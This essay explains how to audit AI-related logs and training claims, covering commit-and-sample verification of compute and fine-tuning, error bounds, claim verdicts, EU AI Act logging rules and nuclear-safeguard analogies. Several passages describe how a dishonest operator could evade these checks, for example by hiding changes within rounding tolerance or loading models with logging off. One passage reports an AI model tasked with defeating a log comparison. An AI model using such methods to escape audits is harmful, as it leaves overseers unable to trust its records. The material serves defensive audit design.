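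Let π be the probability, before anyone reads the log, that the operator committed a violation, and let h be the probability that a violation leaves no entry. If the log shows no violation, then:

P(violation, given a clean log) = πh / (πh + 1 − π)

The formula assumes that a logged violation is always recognisable and that an honest operator's log never appears to show one. For example, if π is 10% and 2% of violations go unlogged, a clean log lowers the probability of a violation to 0.2%. If 90% go unlogged, it lowers the probability only to 9.1%, so reading the log is of little use.

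The average rate can't distinguish these cases. Suppose that ten of the cluster's 10,000 loads used an unapproved model and that the operator hid nine of them. Those nine could be among the 60 missing loads, leaving the average at 0.60%. If the auditor drew 300 loads at random from a complete second record, her sample would have a 74% chance of containing none of the ten. She would then have a good estimate of how often the operator loses ordinary entries but no information about h.

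To estimate h directly, she would need violations discovered without the log, perhaps through a whistleblower. If she knew of ten and all ten were in the log, the 95% upper bound on h would be 26%. With the same 10% starting probability, the chance of a violation despite a clean log would then be up to 2.8%. But violations discovered this way are probably the ones operators hid least carefully, so even 26% may be too low.

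Hidden violations are also likely to be linked. Suppose an operator loads an unapproved model five times and each load has a 90% chance of going unlogged. If the chances are independent, all five loads escape the log 59% of the time. If the 90% is instead the chance that the operator has switched off logging for that model, all five escape 90% of the time. Repeated violations are therefore easier to catch than a single one only if each has a separate chance of being logged.

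### Committing before the sample

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on AI training, treats the developer as a "covert adversary" that will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Past error rates are a poor guide to such a party, because it adapts to the audit. The remedy is commit-and-sample, in which the audited party first commits to all its records, for example by sending their hashes to the verifier, and the verifier then randomly chooses which ones to check.

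The order matters because the party must decide what to falsify before it knows what the verifier will check. The chance of detection then comes from the verifier's random numbers, so she can calculate it without predicting the party's behaviour.

Shavit's proposal applies this idea to the chips that train large models. It has three parts:

- Each chip's built-in software saves a hash of the model weights in its memory at random moments.
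- The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
- Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the transcript that explains each saved hash.

Inspectors can calculate how many chips to examine with the sample-size formula for log entries, replacing the tolerable error rate with the share of chips that contain evidence of a forbidden run. Shavit considers a run that uses at least twice a limit of about 10^25 arithmetic operations. Spread over a year, the excess would occupy 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run will have saved at least one in any 30 days. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, about 0.3% of them will then contain evidence, and inspectors need to examine 771 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching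 the run. For a limit the size of GPT-3's training run, which would need only ten chips for a year, inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 chips a year.

An inspector also has to tell a true transcript from a false one, and Shavit left this problem open. Repeating a full training run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector can only rerun short segments. Small hardware differences make the results vary between runs, so the inspector has to look for an approximate match. A developer might construct a false transcript that leads to the same weights. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests it must pass.

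To address this problem, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, let the developer prove that it fixed the run's random seed in advance. They also used a model's tendency to temporarily fit recently seen data too closely to help show whether a given example was part of the training. Their methods caught every attack then known from earlier research on proving that a training run took place. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, later tested this kind of statistical check and found that it does not reliably detect undeclared data added to a run.

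### Spot checks on a training job

A more recent system, AFTUNE, described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own data. The client never sees the weights and can't otherwise tell whether the provider did all the work it charged for. The procedure is as follows:

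1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before it signs any contract, and the client hashes its own training data.
2. The provider divides the job into blocks, such as four layers of the model over eight training steps, and hashes the numbers that enter and leave each block.
3. It sends the hashes to the client and stores the numbers themselves.
4. After the training, the client picks blocks, and a trusted execution environment on the provider's side recomputes them and compares the results.

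Although the provider computes the hashes, they can still serve as evidence because each block's output is the next block's input. A provider that invents the input to one block must also falsify a neighbouring block, and so on back to the base model and the client's data, whose hashes it can't change.

The hypergeometric formula used earlier for log entries also gives the chance of detection here. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking ten gives a 65% chance of finding at least one. The table shows the calculated chances for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 2,048 examples in blocks of four layers and eight steps.

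| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces the whole model at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

AFTUNE is thus good at catching a provider that skips work to save money, since the provider has to skip a lot to save much. Sabotage is harder to catch because it can be small. In the last row, the provider needs to falsify only one block, so the chance of detection is the share of blocks that the client checks. Using blocks of two layers instead of four would raise that chance to 74.9% but require more hashing. Repeated sabotage is also more likely to be caught at least once. If a provider falsified one block in each of 12 jobs and clients checked 5% of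 the blocks each time, that chance would be 46%.

A client with a particular worry can check the relevant blocks more often. For instance, replacing training examples affects the blocks that take in data. Jin, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attack with 1,401 poisoned examples would affect at least 22 of these blocks, and that checking 10% of them would catch it 90% of the time. The client should wait until training is over, because otherwise the provider can watch when the trusted execution environment runs and may work out which blocks the client favours.

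These calculations assume that checking a false block always exposes it. But rounding makes recomputed numbers differ slightly from the originals, so the check has to allow a tolerance, and an attacker might hide a change within it. For training, the researchers found that successful attacks needed changes far larger than the rounding errors. For checking a model's answers, though, rounding errors in a common 16-bit number format were large enough to hide an attack, so the researchers recommend at least 32 bits.

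AFTUNE can compare numbers because it restarts each block from a recorded state. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework in which the trainer posts its plan before the run, explains that a fresh rerun would not work because two honest runs from different random starting points end with different weights. The verifier can then judge only whether a run looks genuine. This check will sometimes reject an honest run or accept a false one, and the auditor has to correct for both.

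The extra time and storage are substantial but probably bearable for the provider. Training the Llama model took 21% longer and left 146 gigabytes of stored data for 2,048 examples. With AdamW, a widely used training method that keeps more data per weight, it took 33% longer and left 207 gigabytes. Each check took 48 seconds, plus up to 15 seconds of preparation. The job lasted 76 seconds and had at least 128 blocks, so checking them all one after another would take more than an hour and a half. Several environments can share the work, but a client would understandably prefer to check only a sample of the blocks.

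### Work that nobody committed

AFTUNE's client can notice a missing block because the contract specifies how much training the provider must do. The number of models the cluster's operator will load in a month is not set in advance. If the operator loads an unapproved model and commits no record of it, every committed record can still be true and every random check will pass. AFTUNE's provider could also train a second model for someone else without creating any block for the client to check.

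Shavit likewise notes that a company could not prove it hadn't trained other models by publishing hashes of its training transcripts. His proposal therefore depends on a directory of who owns which chips, so that inspectors can sample from a list the developer did not write. The directory has gaps, because many chips already sold lack the necessary security features and some may be impossible to locate.

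A later proposal by Baker and colleagues distinguishes between verifying a party's declared uses of computing power and verifying that there are no undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart describe how the first could support the second. A verifier would rerun part of the declared work, confirm that the work used the chips as claimed, and calculate whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation. The rerun would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

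Commit-and-sample can bound the rate of false entries in a log of model loads, even when the operator is dishonest, as long as the evidence used to check each entry is sound. It can't bound the rate of missing events.

### Attackers who know the rules

An operator may know exactly how the auditor compares the log with the second record. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the contents of the outside ledger, and set it to defeat their comparison. The model found a gap by reusing genuine sentences. The researchers then repaired the rule and told the model about the repair, and all 50 of its new attempts failed.

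The 50 attempts were not independent, because one model made them all and its attempts were probably limited in much the same way each time. If they had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the attacker's success rate would be 5.8%. The result is decent evidence that the repair closed the gap, but a different attacker might find another. A likely place for one is text that the rules don't cover. In an earlier test, the comparison missed two fabrications that happened to be in such text, one in a user's prompt and one in a record of an event.

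An operator who controls the second record can simply edit it to agree with the log. The model provider's copies of the model calls offer some protection against this. All 708 copies matched the ledger exactly, and the researchers reached the same findings on all 84 runs when they checked the copies instead of the ledger. Because the researchers were honest operators, the match shows only that the method works, not how often real operators edit their records. The copies also cover only what passed between the agent program and the model, so an operator could still change the ledger's account of which commands ran.

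### Whether deception has a probability

A sceptic might say that error rates are the wrong way to describe deliberate deception. Engineers can measure how often disks fail and expect the rate to hold next month, but an operator decides whether to lie based on what it stands to gain and how the auditor works. Publishing a low rate of deception could change the rate if auditors relaxed as a result. On this view, the 10% starting probability used above is an opinion, and 2% and 90% are guesses about someone's intentions.

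Much of this is right. No sample of honest months can supply the omission rate among violations, and an auditor who reports a single error rate for a potentially dishonest operator is claiming more than she knows. But some useful probabilities do not depend on the operator's intentions. For the cluster's log, she could report the following:

*If at least 98 of the 9,960 committed entries are false, the chance that all 300 sampled entries pass is below 5%. This assumes that the operator could not predict the sample or change an entry after committing to it, and that the check exposes every false entry it examines.*

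The statement holds whether the operator is honest, careless or determined to cheat, because the only randomness in it comes from the auditor. It does not give the probability that the operator falsified 98 entries.

Liu and Sharma give a guarantee of this form for AI training. Their system writes a signed, chained record of each update to a model's weights and replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. They prove that if at least k updates are invalid, the chance that the verifier accepts the run is below a limit that depends on k. If replaying an invalid update always exposed it, sampling would miss all of 300 invalid updates 5% of the time, but would miss a single one 99% of the time. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower.

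The proof assumes that the trainer can't break the hashes or signatures, which few people would dispute. The fast version of the system also assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate a deliberately scrambled program running on its own computers. That assumption is much less safe when the trainer is the party under suspicion, so the fast version's guarantee deserves less confidence.

An auditor can likewise state what a reader would have to believe about the omission rate among violations. If the starting probability of a violation is 10%, a clean log lowers it below 1% only when fewer than one violation in 11 goes unlogged. A reader may find that easy to accept if they know that an outside company controls the only route to the weights, but should not if they know that the operator can load a model from its own disks with logging switched off.

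## Reporting error rates in an audit

An audit of the cluster's log produces three error rates, and most readers will rely on all of them at once. The auditor therefore needs bounds that are likely to all be correct at the same time, and must explain what they mean for the operator's claims.

### Three bounds at once

Suppose the auditor calculates a 95% upper bound for each rate. Each bound is too low in at most 5% of samples, so at least one of the three could be too low in up to 15% of them. To bring the total back to 5%, she can allow each bound a third of it and use 98.33% confidence. If 300 checks for each rate find no errors, each bound is:

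1 − (0.05/3)^(1/300) = 1.36%

Without the Bonferroni correction, each upper bound would have been 0.99% at 95% confidence. The correction works even when the bounds are related, as they are if the auditor checks the same 300 entries for both commission and corruption. With the correction, she would need 408 clean checks for each rate, instead of 299, to get every bound below 1%.

The shares don't have to be equal. If missing entries matter most, she could allow 3% for the omission bound and 1% for each of the others. The bounds from 300 clean checks would then be 1.16% for omission and 1.52% for the other two. She has to choose the shares before she sees the samples, because otherwise she could give the largest share to whichever rate looked worst.

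If software verifies every entry, the corruption rate has no sampling error, so it needs no share of the 5% error probability, and the other two bounds can each use 97.5% confidence. But if the auditor also estimates the sensitivity of her checks, those estimates need shares too.

The three rates should not be added together. Commission and corruption are both shares of entries, and no entry counts as both, so their sum is the share of entries that are wrong. But omission is a share of loads. If a log has 100 entries for 10,000 loads and half the entries are false, the omission rate is 99.5% and the commission rate is 50%, which add up to a meaningless 149.5%.

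An auditor who needs a single figure can add counts instead. For the cluster, three bounds of 1.36% allow at most 135 unrecorded loads, 135 false entries and 135 corrupt entries, for a total of 405 errors. This total counts a rewritten entry twice.

### Claims and verdicts

A reader cannot tell from these bounds whether the operator's claim is true. Zhao's method for deciding this starts by making the claim specific enough to check. The claim must state the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

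In Zhao's teaching example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The rewritten claim is narrower, but an outsider can check it. It covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, an authorisation server (software that issues permissions) must hold an earlier approval that names the recipient and the attachment.

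A claim that every action met a policy then receives one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records include every action covered by the claim, and every action met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the evidence establishes neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

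One email is enough to contradict the firm's claim. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed the email in a chat window, but the authorisation server has no approval for it. For another email, the firm followed the policy according to three separately written records. That establishes compliance for that email, but every other email would have to pass too before the claim held for the month.

When the violation is a missing item, such as an approval, Zhao requires the record that should contain it to be complete, since otherwise the item might have existed and been lost. The cluster's auditor meets this condition when she looks for a load's entry, because she has all 9,960 entries covered by the final checkpoint.

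One confirmed load of an unapproved model disproves a claim that the cluster loaded only approved models, whatever the log's error rates are. But the log contains false entries, and an entry naming an unapproved model could be one of them, so the auditor should trace it to a download record before treating the load as confirmed.

A low omission rate does not rule out a violation. An upper bound of 0.1% would still allow ten unrecorded loads in 10,000, and any of them could have used an unapproved model.

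### A sample report

The report below covers the cluster's month and uses illustrative figures. The auditor's software verified every entry, so the corruption rate needs no confidence bound. She estimated the sensitivity of her other two checks, so the 5% chance of error is split equally among the four remaining bounds, giving each 98.75% confidence.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1. The operator attested every model load on the cluster. 2. Every load used a model on the approved list, version 3. |
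| Period and unit | One month of 30 days. The unit is one load on one server, dated by the time of the load. An entry was due within an hour. |
| Records and writers | The operator's software wrote the log of 9,960 entries. An outside witness holds hourly checkpoints. A storage company wrote the list of 10,000 downloads. |
| Matching rule | Same server, same hash of the weights, and times within one minute of each other. |
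| Sampling | After the final checkpoint, the auditor used a random number generator to pick 300 downloads and 300 of the entries that verify. |
| Omission | Two of 300 loads had no entry. The operator agrees that both loads happened. Upper bound: 2.74% of loads, or 273. |
| Commission | All 300 entries had a matching download. Upper bound: 1.48% of entries, or 147. |
| Corruption | Ten of 9,960 entries (0.10%) failed verification. The cause is unknown. |
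| Joint confidence | At least 95% that both upper bounds hold, in the sense of repeated samples. |
| Errors in the checks | Each check found all 200 errors that a colleague had planted, so its sensitivity is at least 97.8%. The search for missing entries also raised three false alarms, all caused by a server's old name. The auditor removed them. |
| Independence | The operator and the storage company have no owners or staff in common. The auditor assumes that they did not work together to hide loads. |
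| Keys | Each server has its own key, which the auditor matched to its processor. She assumes that nobody extracted a key, but the operator owns the servers and could have done so. |
| What no record could show | Loads from a server's own disk, loads on undisclosed servers, and downloads that the storage company failed to record. |
| Verdict on claim 1 | Contradicted by the two loads with no entry. |
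| Verdict on claim 2 | Undecidable. The missing evidence is an independent record of every load, including loads from the servers' own disks. |

Two missing entries in 300 give an upper bound of 2.68% on the omission rate at 98.75% confidence. Dividing by the lowest plausible sensitivity, 97.8%, raises this bound to 2.74%. The same correction raises the commission bound from 1.45% to 1.48%. The correction assumes that real errors are no harder to find than the planted ones.

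The bounds need no correction for clustered errors, because the auditor sampled single records.

The report should also state whether the auditor received the whole log. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend that every export of a log state the period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software can't determine whether an export is complete, it should mark it as incomplete. They admit that their own software originally got this wrong.

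Brundage and colleagues add that audit findings should list the conditions under which they remain valid, and should lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For the cluster, the auditor should withdraw the omission bound if the storage company turns out to have missed downloads, and reconsider the evidence from signatures if someone discovers that a key was stolen.

### When to report a rate

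The verdict on claim 1 would be the same if 2,000 loads were missing instead of 60. A customer comparing two logging systems needs error rates to tell these cases apart, and so does an investigator deciding how much to trust the log.

A rate can also settle a claim that includes a tolerance. Zhao leaves sampling aside, but the three verdicts are easy to adapt if the auditor states the confidence level. With two missing entries in 300:

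- The claim that at most 5% of loads have no entry is supported, because the upper bound is 2.74%.
- The claim that at most 0.05% have no entry is contradicted, because at that rate only about 1% of samples would have two or more missing.
- The claim that at most 1% have no entry is undecidable, because the sample is compatible with rates on both sides.

In the last case, the auditor's sample is too small to confirm the 1% claim. The claim is true, since the cluster's true omission rate is 0.60%, but the auditor would need about 1,700 checks to have a slightly better than even chance of confirming it at 95% confidence.

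A rate is a poor way to report a violation of a ban. If one of the 10,000 loads used a forbidden model, a violation rate of 0.01% would be accurate but would make the finding look trivial. The auditor should describe that load and give the verdict, and use rates only to report how well the logging works.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), the logs have three purposes: identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and helping the organisations that use it to monitor its operation. Article 12 does not specify a format or fields, or require the logs to be tamper-proof.

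The article, written by someone building a tool for signing agent logs, argues that a chain of signatures made with a key the agent does not hold would satisfy the aim of Article 12. It may, but the chain cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. Zhao makes the related objection that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

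The Act also requires operators to keep logs for at least six months. An auditor who arrives in the eighth month may find that the operator has lawfully deleted some entries. She should not count these as omissions, but she can't verify them, so an audit needs to start before the six months end.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. For AI in products already regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The core requirements have not changed. Sharif's proposed log format, published in March, gives the old date of August 2026.

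### Draft standards for logging

Two standards in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, would add detail to Article 12. Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither was final in June. In September, according to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was under approval. The EU has since legally recognized its first standard under the Act, but Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, not logging.

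CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, requires logging functions to produce logs "accurately representing" events. The documentation must explain how the system handles failures, such as a log running out of memory. The operator or developer chooses which events to log according to risk, and could lower the omission rate by choosing fewer. The documentation must justify that choice, so an auditor can challenge the justification.

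CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft from May 2026, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". An operator that says its log has integrity may mean only that nobody has altered the entries, a much weaker claim. The draft also says the logs should let an authority verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market. This is close to the question about approved models on the cluster.

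Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a scheduled load that failed to start on the cluster could need an entry. If 40 such failures left no entries, the operator would have 100 omissions among 10,040 events, and the omission rate would rise from 0.60% to 1.00%.

Article 12 sets no numerical tolerance for missing or false entries, and neither do the general requirements of these two drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that lets an AI standard skip its final vote after a successful consultation. Comments from the consultation then go into the next version, so anyone who asks for a tolerance may have to wait for that version.

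Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force deal mainly with tampering. Under Sharif's format, a verifier that finds a single mismatched hash must flag the log as tampered. This amounts to zero tolerance for broken links, so even an accidentally flipped bit would count as tampering. The draft's stated expiry date was 29 September 2026.

A September draft on identity for AI agents, from one of the task force's working groups, also requires tampering with audit records to be detectable. Zhao points out that the draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient, which an auditor needs to match the log with a second record.

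Whichever of these drafts is used, someone must still decide how much assurance an audit should provide. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. They recommend the first, which they consider the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say the third and fourth are not yet feasible. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out deception large enough to matter. Their summary sets no error rate for any level. The audit in the sample report could not reach the fourth level, because the operator could hide loads from every record the auditor has.

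### Detection targets in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, uses numerical targets when it checks whether states have diverted nuclear material from declared peaceful uses. The targets specify an amount of material, a deadline for detecting its diversion and a probability of detection. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kilograms, roughly what a state might need for one bomb. The deadline is about a month if the plutonium has not been in a reactor since it was separated. For the most sensitive material, inspectors have traditionally aimed for a detection probability of around 90%, with lower targets for less sensitive material.

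The number of items to inspect follows approximately from:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the number of falsified items that would make up the chosen amount, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For the cluster's 9,960 entries and a detection probability of 90%, the formula gives these results:

| False entries the audit must be able to detect | Entries to check |
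|---|---|
| 98 | about 230 |
| 10 | about 2,050 |
| 1 | about 8,960 |

D is hard to choose because, while eight kilograms of plutonium has a physical meaning, no number of false entries separates a harmless log from a dangerous one, and a single unapproved load could be serious. The approach suits large training runs better, as in Shavit's proposal for inspecting AI chips.

Nuclear inspectors can also weigh the remaining material and look for a shortfall. Loading a model leaves no such shortfall, because the original file is still there. The nearest equivalent to consumed material is computing time, which is too coarse a measure to reveal one short load.

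The detection probabilities also apply only to declared material. The agency uses other evidence, such as satellite images and environmental samples, to look for secret facilities. A 90% target for declared plutonium does not indicate the chance of finding an undeclared plant. An auditor who adopted a similar target for log entries would still need separate evidence about unrecorded loads.

States are also harder to audit than most companies. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.
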